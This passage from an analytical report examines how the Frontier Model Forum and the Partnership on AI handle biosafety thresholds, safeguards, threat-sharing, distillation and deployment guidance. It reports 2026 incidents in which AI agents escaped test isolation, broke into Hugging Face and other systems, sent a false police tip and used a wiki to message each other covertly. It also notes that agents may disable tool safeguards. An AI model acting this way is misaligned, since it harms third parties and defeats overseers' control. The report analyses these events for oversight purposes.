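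The Forum recorded some disagreement in this brief, which it did not do in its general briefs on evaluations. Many experts wanted companies to publish how they had enhanced a model for testing, for instance by training it further or giving it extra software. Others disagreed, and without enough consensus to make this information public, the Forum defaulted to putting it in the trusted tier. The information matters because a low score means little if the evaluators made little effort to draw out the model's abilities. The Forum suggested that companies could still publish a rough measure of effort, such as the number of hours spent.

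### The non-expert threshold and the members' own wording

In May, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that its members' frameworks typically contained "slight variations on the same core" threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift".

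The Forum considers this capability threshold a compromise between other options. A limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to apply, but it is a poor guide to danger. A limit on the probability and severity of harm would measure the danger directly, but nobody can estimate those reliably. Even a model that reaches the capability threshold may not enable an attack, because an attacker would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials. The Forum therefore wants companies to use the threshold mainly to decide whether to assess a model further or add safeguards. It also wants them to rely on several kinds of evidence, since a single test is unlikely to be conclusive.

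The table compares this threshold with the nearest equivalent at each member, using the wording the Forum collected in May 2025.

| | Who gets help | With what | Compared with | First framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Forum's core threshold | People with limited scientific expertise | Obtaining, producing or deploying biological threats | Other available resources | |
| Anthropic (CBRN-3) | People with a basic science or technical background | Obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons | Online resources of 2023 | September 2023 |
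| OpenAI (High) | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | A low-resourced actor | Causing a mass casualty event | No baseline in the quoted wording | May 2024 |
| Amazon | A non-expert | Reliably producing and deploying a CBRN weapon | Publicly available research and tools | February 2025 |
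| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Complex chemical and biological work | Publicly available research and tools | February 2025 |
| Microsoft (part of High) | A medium-skilled actor, such as someone with a science education | Developing and delivering a known CBRN threat | No baseline in the quoted wording | February 2025 |

The members share a basic worry, but their definitions differ by more than "slight variations". Google DeepMind defines the attacker by resources, while Anthropic assumes someone with funding and up to a year to spend. A well-funded amateur would therefore fall within Anthropic's threshold but perhaps outside Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind also looks for a substantial increase in someone's ability to cause mass casualties, whereas OpenAI looks for meaningful help in creating a known threat.

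The companies' labels are harder to compare than their definitions because the same label can mean different things. OpenAI and Microsoft both use "High" for help to someone with a basic technical or scientific education, though OpenAI calls this person a novice and Microsoft calls them medium-skilled. Microsoft moves up to "Critical" if a model significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled actor to develop and deliver a known threat. OpenAI reserves "Critical" for models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or that could complete the whole process without human intervention.

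The companies also measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021 and Anthropic with the online resources available in 2023, so anything useful that appeared between those years counts towards uplift for OpenAI but not for Anthropic. Amazon's baseline moves as public tools improve. The Forum recognizes the advantage of a fixed year, since a moving baseline can hide a dangerous rise in what models can do. But it thinks a fixed year may become too inflexible, and it left the choice open.

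The Forum also left "significant" undefined. In a virology trial of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 where the model worked as an agent, according to the summary in *RSP Evaluations*. The Forum's wording gives no way to tell whether an improvement of that size is significant. OpenAI's threshold is similarly vague, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, because it could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The Forum suggested in May 2025 that a common definition might be useful, but neither of its next two biological briefs supplies one.

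All six members had published thresholds before the Forum wrote this brief, so the brief mostly records existing agreement. The Forum's meetings could still have influenced some of the members' frameworks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft wrote theirs after the biology group had begun its work, and OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the source of the quoted OpenAI wording, less than four weeks before the brief appeared. The published texts cannot show whether the meetings had any effect.

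Later changes do not show much movement towards the Forum's wording. Anthropic, for instance, now separates known weapons from novel ones.

According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's definitions, the lower threshold, CB-1, covers significant help for people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, in making or obtaining weapons with catastrophic potential and deploying them. This is close to the company's earlier wording. Anthropic changed its higher threshold, for novel weapons, more noticeably in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, the old version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. In the new version, the test is whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel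 weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it moves the wording further from the Forum's, which refers to small groups and moderately resourced state programmes.

The companies agree more closely on when to act. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold, so it released the model in 2025 with the stricter safeguards that the threshold requires, according to a summary of the model's *System card*. That same year, OpenAI treated one of its models as High as a precaution, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, according to wording preserved by ConductAtlas. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies all three GPT-5.6 models as High for biological and chemical risk. Acting despite doubt makes the vague wording less dangerous, because a company need not settle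 what "significant" means before it adds protections.

### Safeguards, and agents that use biological tools

The Forum turned to these protections in July 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards by five functions:

- limiting what the model knows, for example by removing dangerous material from its training data
- training the model to refuse harmful requests
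- detecting and blocking misuse
- controlling who can use the model and for what
- helping others to defend society, for example by sharing information with companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA

It also separates safeguards inside the model from those in the surrounding software and those in wider society. Combining them helps because each will sometimes fail. If one safeguard stops 90% of attempts and another independently stops 90% of the rest, only 1% get through. But if the same trick defeats both, the second adds no protection. The Forum therefore recommends layers that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

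This taxonomy marks which techniques appear in members' frameworks. Of the 15 technical safeguards listed, only two appear in all six frameworks: refusal training and automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Another seven, including data filtering and staged release, appear in some frameworks, and the Forum marks the remaining six only as experimental or proposed. The Forum does not say which company lacks which safeguard. The marks are based on companies' written policies, which may differ from what they use. The Forum also makes no claim about which combination of safeguards works best.

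One of the experimental ideas was to restrict some capabilities to verified researchers or institutions. By June 2026 OpenAI was doing something similar with a biology model, which its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes as available only to trusted organisations with strong security. The timing is consistent with the idea having reached OpenAI through the Forum, but OpenAI had its own reasons to limit access to such a model, and biologists had long restricted access to sensitive data.

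The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) covers agents that use biological tools, a gap in the earlier briefs, which mostly concern a person asking a model for help. Biological tools are AI systems trained on biological data, and many are hard to use without expertise in both biology and computing. An agent could choose the tool, prepare the inputs and interpret the results, which would lower the barrier for non-experts even if the agent added nothing to biological science. It could also increase the maximum possible harm by helping experts design things they could not have designed before.

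Testing the model and the tool separately could miss both effects, so the Forum wants developers to test them together. It also wants monitoring to cover the agent's use of tools, code and data, because each message may look harmless on its own. Safeguards within the tools are unlikely to be enough, because recent experiments suggest that agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. These demands are specific, but the Forum says only that "some" developers may be well placed to carry out the evaluations. To support making agent testing a priority, it cites a document that Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs had published two weeks earlier, so here too it was partly passing on a member's view.

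### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum also contributes to biosafety by funding research. Its four founding members set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023. Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn also contributed. The Forum puts the fund at $12 million, four times its own operating revenue in 2025, but does not say how much came from the founding members.

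The AI Safety Fund's first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biological tests, other dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI. The second gave more than $5.2 million to 11. The average grant rose from about $333,000 to $473,000. More than 100 proposals competed for the second round, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Several winners work on biology. For example, the California Institute of Technology is developing a way to detect proteins that imitate known threats, and the company Faculty AI is automating red-teaming for biosecurity. Other grants went to research on cyberattacks and on agents that scheme against their users.

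The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, originally ran the fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* called Meridian the fund's "independent administrator". The Forum took over because Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing down. This removed a layer of separation, since the companies whose models the grantees study now govern the organisation that manages the grants. A researcher who hopes for another grant has some reason to avoid embarrassing them. The Forum could reduce this problem by letting outsiders choose the recipients and by publishing their names and any conflicts of interest. It describes its selection process only as a "rigorous review". The remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still listed only two rounds in August 2026.

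### The Virology Capabilities Test in system cards

The fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity group SecureBio developed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes it as a set of 322 questions, many with original photographs or microscope images, about solving practical problems in virology research. In the Forum's taxonomy, it is a benchmark. It measures hazardous knowledge and, because a model must interpret images, scientific reasoning. SecureBio makes the questions available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

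According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), its report on that model, describes the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". The fund helped pay for the test, the Forum helped distribute it, and Anthropic, a Forum member, used it. Anthropic was still using it in June 2026, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 included it among the tests for the CB-1 threshold.

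Model scores on the test have risen quickly. Experts averaged about 22%. TakeOverBench lists 35% for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. *RSP Evaluations* reports 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, about 2.6 times the expert average. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reported that Claude had gone from below the expert level to comfortably above it within a year.

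OpenAI's models have also been given the test, at least once by SecureBio, which made it. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scored about 54%. SecureBio also had access to a version without safeguards or learned refusals, since refusals can hide a model's knowledge. When SecureBio tested another unreleased model, it noted that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two related biology tests.

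The VCT has also spread beyond the Forum, so a company did not need to be a member to benefit from the Forum. Reflection AI, which is not a member, reported results on the text-only part of the test in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* counts the VCT among the three most common publicly described benchmarks in developers' biological evaluations.

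It is harder to say how much of this would have happened without the Forum. SecureBio had already published a benchmark on laboratory assistance in 2024, and it might have found another funder for a good virology test. Anthropic also credits the Center for AI Safety with contributing to its VCT evaluation. But a developer is more likely to adopt a test quickly if its rivals use the same one, and a shared channel makes it easier for them to adopt the same test. The Forum probably helped the test spread faster, even if the test would have existed without it.

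The test has also become less useful as reassurance. When models scored below the experts, their results were some evidence that they could not replace an expert. The leading models now score well above the experts, so the test can still rank them but cannot help a company argue that a model is below the threshold. Nor does a high score show that a novice could do the physical work with a model's help. To investigate this, the Forum is funding a large laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. Novices attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure, some with help from an AI model and others with only the internet, and the researchers compare the two groups' success.

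### Withheld results and outside checks

There are strong reasons to keep some of this work private. A detailed report of a successful test could show a malicious reader which model to use, what to ask it and which obstacle it can remove. Even a report without technical details could create an attention hazard by alerting people to a form of misuse they had not considered. Once someone has learned biological knowledge, it cannot be taken back the way a software flaw can be patched. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends wider disclosure only where there is high confidence that it will do no harm.

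But the same secrecy also hides careless tests. Epoch AI argues that benchmarks are the only biological evaluations whose reported results outsiders can clearly interpret, because developers reveal too little about the others. The Forum's tiers would change little about this, since they keep the details of uplift studies within trusted networks or entirely private. Yet these studies come closest to measuring what a person could do with a model. Readers can see how small Anthropic's acquisition trial was only because the company published the number of participants.

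Even for benchmarks, outsiders may need more than a score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist of the information that third parties need for a meaningful review. Experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies contributed to the checklist. Reviewers can check a company's report against such a list, whereas the Forum's tiers leave much more to the company's judgement.

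Some of the experts whom the Forum consulted sensibly proposed reducing the conflict by requiring more transparency when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. If the claim is true, the test results give attackers little to exploit, and if it is false, outside reviewers may find the mistake before anyone gets hurt. When a model has crossed a threshold, the company could publish only the overall level of risk and keep the dangerous details private. The Forum reported this proposal but did not adopt it as a rule. The Forum also allows companies to restrict material for commercial reasons, so an outsider who is refused information cannot tell whether the company is protecting the public or a trade secret.

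Independent testers offer a partial solution, because they can see sensitive details and publish a judgement. SecureBio did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, and its full technical report includes all the benchmark scores and describes the method. But SecureBio relied on OpenAI for access to the model and for assurance that the version it tested was representative of the one due for release. It also received a grant in the second round of the AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI helped to finance. None of this shows that SecureBio softened its findings, but it is a good reason to have a second tester without such ties.

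The laboratory study with Sentinel Bio will be a harder test of the Forum's approach. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts reviews the results, and its review determines whether and when they are published. This is better than leaving the choice to the companies. It would be better still if the board always published the headline result and the number of participants, since neither would help anyone build a weapon.

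## Confidential exchange of threat information among the Forum's members

The Forum's biology briefs reserve the most sensitive test results for trusted networks and private channels, one of which the Forum runs itself. Since March 2025 its six members have been able to tell each other in confidence about flaws in their models, attacks on them and dangerous things the models can do. Though it is the hardest for outsiders to check, this channel could be the most direct way either body offers to share safety information, because a warning from a rival can reach the right engineers without waiting for a published brief.

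### The agreement of March 2025

The Forum first practised on material that two members had already published. After Anthropic described several ways to jailbreak models and OpenAI reported on threats, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It also spent about a year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what the companies could exchange and what legal protection they needed. All six members signed the resulting agreement, which covers three kinds of information:

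- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt a model's training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who the attackers may be and what technical traces they leave
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with CBRN weapons, offensive hacking or acting autonomously

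The agreement is voluntary, so a company that signed it may share everything it finds or nothing. Information about flaws is probably the easiest to share, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. Information about capabilities is harder to share, because a company that warns its rivals about what an unreleased model can do also shows them how far its research has progressed.

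Sharing of this kind creates two legal problems. A detailed account of a flaw can give away trade secrets about how a company builds its models or filters. Antitrust law also restricts what competitors may tell each other, because private discussions of their products could lead to agreements on prices or release dates. The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure antitrust compliance, but it describes them only in outline. Two of the protections are the agreement's narrow scope and a limit on how recipients may use the information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. For example, a member may generate training data to close a known safety gap, but it may not use a rival's disclosure to improve its product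 in other ways.

These limits are sensible but difficult to enforce, because an engineer who has learned what a rival's model can do will remember it when planning their own company's next model. A private agreement also can't stop a regulator from bringing an antitrust case. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough.

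### What the members say they have shared

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared the information the agreement covers. It mentioned security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A collection of jailbreaks could be very useful, since a company can run all of them against its own model and see which work.

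The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A question about how a virus infects human cells might come from a student or from someone planning an attack, and a company has to decide how fully its model should answer. The guidance and test data are the most specific product the Forum has described from this channel, and it said it aimed to share more about them later in 2026.

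The Forum did not say how many warnings the members had exchanged, how many of the six had sent any, or how long a warning usually took to arrive. It also did not describe a case in which a warning led a company to fix something. In May it added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", again without an example. Members have good reasons to keep unfixed flaws secret, but the Forum could publish a yearly total of warnings, or describe a flaw that every member has since fixed, without revealing any. For now, the evidence that the sharing works comes from the Forum itself, which the members fund and govern.

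Figures on who contributes would be especially useful, because a member can benefit from the others' warnings without sending any, and each warning it sends exposes a weakness. If two companies sent nearly all the warnings, the channel might still make all six safer, but membership would be poor evidence that the other four were open about their problems.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum's May brief separates three activities that people often confuse. The table summarises its distinctions.

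| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing, usually before any particular incident | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as the company identifies an incident |
| Direction | Between all the participants | One way, typically from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Actors | Companies, researchers and governments | Regulators and oversight bodies, which receive the report | The company's own teams, affected parties and outside specialists |
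| Purpose | To learn together and prevent harm | To let authorities oversee safety and security | To contain the damage and recover |

Suppose a criminal uses a new jailbreak to make a member's model help with an attack on a water company's network. The member blocks the account, repairs its safeguards and warns the water company. If the law requires it, the member also reports the incident to the authority before the deadline. It then shares the jailbreak and any traces of the attacker with the other five members, so that they can test their own models and look for the same person among their customers.

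Suppose the member's own testers had found the jailbreak a month before the attack. The law probably would not have required the company to report anything at that point, but the company could already have warned the other members. The Forum considers voluntary sharing generally better suited than formal reporting to near misses and early signs like this one. That is probably right, so the channel's value depends heavily on how early members share what they find.

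The Forum's role is limited to sharing information. Two days after the brief came out, it told a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". It also warns against rules that could make participation in a sharing scheme trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less. The concern is reasonable, but the Forum's position also suits its members, since a company could tell five competitors about a danger without any government knowing. The Forum's founding mandate was to build channels that included governments, but in May 2026 it was still exploring how to share information with them.

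### Adversarial distillation

The best-documented use of the channel is to share information about the copying of members' models through distillation, which means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Companies often distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses "adversarial" for covert copying, which often breaks the terms of use set by the teacher's developer.

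Copiers particularly want a model's chain of thought, which companies usually hide entirely from users. They may ask the model to explain its answers to hard scientific questions, correct a draft chain of reasoning, or grade other answers and justify the marks. Ordinary users make the same requests, so a single request is little evidence of copying. A copier who spreads requests across several providers may look harmless to each of them, which gives companies a practical reason to share information.

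The Forum presents distillation mainly as a safety problem. A student model can acquire its teacher's abilities without its safeguards, so a distilled model might be good at writing attack software but have little training to refuse requests for it. The Forum's director also warned Congress that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their own AI programmes, and that anyone could misuse a distilled model once its developer released it openly (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He asked for clearer legal guidance specifically on sharing information about distillation.

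The press account focuses more on money. Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about distillation that violated their terms of service. The report relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. One source said US officials had estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars in annual profit. OpenAI pointed to a memo in which it had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work.

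The channel therefore seems to protect both safety and commercial assets. A company that distilled a member's model and then added excellent safeguards would pose much less danger to the public, but it could take just as many customers from the member. The Forum's safety argument would justify little effort against such a company, even though the commercial argument would be as strong as before. No public account shows whether members distinguish such companies from more dangerous copiers. The Forum's list of abilities that copiers want also includes general reasoning and image processing, which are less closely tied to mass harm than biology or hacking.

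Members have a stronger incentive to share information about outsiders who copy their models than about their own mistakes, because reporting distillation protects their revenue and puts the blame on someone else, while reporting a failed safety test embarrasses them. Evidence that the channel works for distillation is therefore weak evidence that it works for everything else the agreement covers.

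### The incidents of 2026

A harder test of the agreement came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents belonging to several members acted outside their permitted bounds. Some reached the internet from tests that should have kept them isolated, then entered other organisations' systems. The agreement clearly covers this subject, since the Forum names model autonomy as a capability of concern.

In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, on 11 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of OpenAI's teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand the significance of what the agents were doing.

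Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company also went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the attack had affected its own data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the attack until 20 July, and it told the public on 21 July.

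OpenAI went public within about a day of understanding what had happened, so a private warning could hardly have given the other members much of a head start. An earlier warning might have helped more, because eight weeks passed between the first sighting of forbidden internet access and the public announcement, and other developers could have used that time to check whether their own tests were properly isolated. But the failure began inside OpenAI, which could not warn its rivals about a danger that its own security leaders had not yet recognised.

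Anthropic's response shows how the lesson did travel. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the company attributes its own review to OpenAI's public disclosure. It started on 23 July, two days after the announcement, according to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. Anthropic checked more than 141,000 records of tests and found that its models had accessed the systems of three organisations. Two of the three had not noticed until Anthropic told them, as Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reported. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July and encouraged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. In August Meta reported a similar incident, according to UKTN's *Rogue AIs are wreaking havoc, what is going on?*

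One Forum member's experience clearly changed what another member did, not just what its policy documents said. But the known trigger was a public announcement, and there is no public evidence that members warned each other through the Forum. They may have done so, since a confidential channel would leave few traces, and OpenAI could have sent technical details that made Anthropic's search easier. But if Anthropic had received a useful warning in June, it would probably not have waited until 23 July to start looking.

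Other incidents took much longer to become public. The dates below come from OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face case and two versions of an Associated Press timeline, *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026; ABC News, 2026).

| Incident | Date | Public disclosure | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems | From 11 July | 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its role | 10 days |
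| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | 14 weeks |
| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to a Philadelphia police website | 18 July | By 10 October | At most 12 weeks |

These intervals include any time before a company discovered the problem, so they do not measure deliberate delay. In another case, OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, and Moody (2026) wrote in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seemed to have known about it for many months before it became public. Sometimes outsiders found the problem first. On 28 September the research laboratory Transluce told the Canadian government about failed attempts by AI agents to hack a government website in May and June. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

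*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating that many incidents by late September. Companies cannot usefully send each other every record at that scale, so they need a common way to identify the serious cases. The Forum's jailbreak rating framework may eventually help them do this for jailbreaks, but it does not rate agents that leave their test environments.

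The largest members have also been talking to each other directly. Lehane said in mid-September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's account of this work did not mention the Forum. Relationships that began at the Forum may have made these talks easier. But if the three companies prefer to settle urgent matters among themselves, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could miss information that the Forum's channel should give them.

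### An older model, and the question of non-members

Banks have shared warnings about cyberattacks for much longer. US financial firms set up the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) in 1999. Its thousands of members include small banks and credit unions as well as the largest institutions. It issues alerts around the clock, some in a form that members' security software can read. It also works with the US Treasury and other government agencies, which can use it to pass warnings to the industry.

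The Forum's channel has six members, and no government takes part. The Forum has published nothing about how quickly the channel works. Some of the gap between it and FS-ISAC, the financial industry's channel, is to be expected. FS-ISAC has had more than 25 years to develop, and much of what it handles is easy to standardise, such as an attacker's internet address. A description of how an agent escaped from a test is longer and more ambiguous, and it may reveal more about the sender's product. A small group may also speak more frankly. Still, banks compete with each other too, and they found ways to include small firms and work with government. Meserole told Congress that many AI developers already have their own voluntary channels to the US government, so officials may learn of some dangers from individual companies.

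The Hugging Face incident shows a drawback of the Forum's small membership. Hugging Face knew that someone was attacking it, and OpenAI had the records that could identify the attacker. Hugging Face was not a Forum member, so the agreement gave the two companies no way to combine this information. A channel that included more companies might have helped them do so before 20 July, but only if someone at OpenAI had been looking for a match.

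In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still working on this and described the channel as a pilot among the same six firms. There is no public sign that an outside company has joined, including in the Forum's list of publications, whose latest entry is dated 31 July 2026. Admitting outsiders will be awkward while distillation is one of the topics discussed, because some of the developers that most need safety warnings may be those that members suspect of copying their models.

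## How the Partnership on AI writes guidance with companies and civil society

The Forum's private channel is open only to its six members, but the Partnership on AI involves outsiders before it starts writing. Company employees sit on the Partnership's committees with academics, journalists and campaigners, and anyone can comment on drafts of its larger documents. The resulting guidance covers a wider range of topics than the Forum's, including weapons and wages.

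### Committees, comments and who decides the wording

The Partnership's steering committee on safety-critical AI began work on guidance for developers of foundation models in 2022. The committee included people from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor. A workshop with IBM in April 2023 formally started the drafting, and a working group met over the summer. The Partnership on AI (2023) released the text on 24 October, just before the first international summit on AI safety, and took public comments until 15 January 2024.

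*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* lists the working group's 15 members. Eight worked for technology companies: Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five came from outside institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and two were Partnership staff. Companies had a narrow majority, and Amazon was the only current Forum member not represented. The five members from outside institutes were policy and research specialists, and none came from a trade union or a consumer group, although the guidance deals with workers and consumers.

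The members of the group did not have to endorse the result, and the Partnership warns readers not to take the text as the view of any contributor or organisation. The Partnership describes itself as the "primary arbiter" of the wording of its framework on synthetic media, meaning realistic images, video and sound that AI has generated or altered. A company can argue against a sentence it dislikes, but the Partnership's staff decide. This makes it easier to include demands that companies would have removed from a text of their own. It also lets a company help write the guidance without promising to follow any of it.

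When only member firms draft guidance, as at the Forum, safety staff can discuss an unfixed weakness more freely, because a legal agreement covers the few companies involved and no broadcasters or campaigners are present. They also share enough expertise to go into detail. The Forum's report on capability assessments explains how to decide whether a new model needs deeper testing than the last one, while the Partnership mostly tells developers to have "comprehensive" evaluation policies. But if all six Forum members would rather avoid a subject, nobody involved in the drafting has a reason to raise it.

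The Partnership's method makes such omissions less likely, but it takes longer. Drafting the synthetic media framework took a year and involved more than 50 organisations, with a steering committee and a working group that each met every two weeks. Public commenters on the deployment guidance wanted more on openly released models and on the responsibilities of companies other than the original developer, so the Partnership published a new document on both subjects in July 2024. The Forum has rarely given the public a similar chance to change its texts, though it is now taking comments on its jailbreak ratings.

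### How capability and release select the practices

A developer using the deployment guidance first says how capable its model is and how it plans to release it. The Partnership's website then displays the practices for that combination. There are three levels of capability:

- **Specialised:** models for one narrow task with little potential for harm, such as generating music
- **Advanced:** chatbots, image generators, voice imitation, models that write code and some scientific models
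- **Frontier:** general-purpose models that go well beyond the current state of the art

There are also four types of release. With open access, anyone can download the model's weights. With restricted access, people use the model through the company's own website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. In closed development, only the company and a few outside testers have access to the model. A research release shares a technique or demonstration that would need much more work before anyone could sell it.

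This makes 12 combinations. The Partnership has written 22 guidelines, and more of them apply as models become more capable and more widely available. Most contain baseline practices, which the Partnership calls suggested minimums, and recommended practices that go further. A developer that is unsure of its model's level should choose the higher one, and should repeat the process if an update adds major new abilities.

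The Partnership's definition of "frontier" is a weak point. The Partnership put GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in the advanced category along with Claude and ChatGPT. A company whose model only matches its best rival's could argue that the model is not a frontier model and follow a shorter list. The Forum's broader definition would include that company. However, the Partnership also counts the ability to act in the real world as a sign of a frontier model. That ability was unusual in 2023, but today an ordinary assistant that books restaurant tables has it.

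### A frontier model under restricted release

The 2024 expanded version of the Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) sets out 22 guidelines in four groups. All 22 apply to a company that plans to train a model clearly ahead of all others and sell access to it through an API.

The five guidelines on research and development start before training. The company forecasts what the model will be able to do and writes a "pre-systems card", which describes its plans for training data, testing and safety. It submits this card to regulators where the law requires. Under the recommended practices, the company also writes a "safety case" explaining why the model is safe enough to develop, and shows the card to independent experts. It begins with a smaller model, looks for risks and deals with them as it scales up. From the beginning, it protects the model against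 theft and decides in what circumstances it would not release the model.

Six guidelines cover the period before release. Under them, specialists in security, ethics and social science help the company's safety staff test the model. The company gives outside researchers enough access, computing power and time to run their own evaluations, and independent experts try to make the model misbehave. The company then publishes a "key ingredient list", which can include the computing power used in training, the model's size and design, and the company's approach to training data. It may withhold details that would create a serious risk of harm. It also writes instructions for developers who will build on the model, checks customers' identity or eligibility, limits how many requests they can make and filters harmful content.

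Four guidelines apply after release. The company should monitor how people use the model. It should give staff and outsiders a secure way to report incidents, and notify regulators and partners of critical ones. It should set criteria for restricting the model to certain uses, suspending it or retiring it permanently. It should also work with others on common standards for reporting misuse and, ideally, publish regular figures.

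The last seven guidelines cover effects on society and apply throughout. The company should assess the model's effects on human rights, measure its environmental costs, provide ways to label AI-generated media and set a threshold for disclosing severe risks to jobs. It should also ensure that the people who label its data earn more than their local living wage. An outsider could check those wages against a figure, but most of the other practices can't be checked that way.

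The most ambitious idea in the guidance is the pre-systems card, which asks a company to explain its safety plans before it spends heavily on training, when changing course costs less. But the Partnership does not specify what test result should stop a release, and it sets no capability thresholds like those in frontier safety frameworks. A company that finds a danger should "address identified risks and adapt deployment plans accordingly", which could mean cancelling the release or adding another filter.

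The Partnership names the Forum as an organisation that can help develop ways to assess new risks and evaluate models internally and externally. This is understandable, since the Forum's members have more experience with these tests, but it leaves some of the most important technical decisions to a body in which civil society has no vote. A campaigner could help persuade the Partnership to demand an evaluation, but the companies would still have most of the influence over what counts as passing it.

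### What changes with open or closed release

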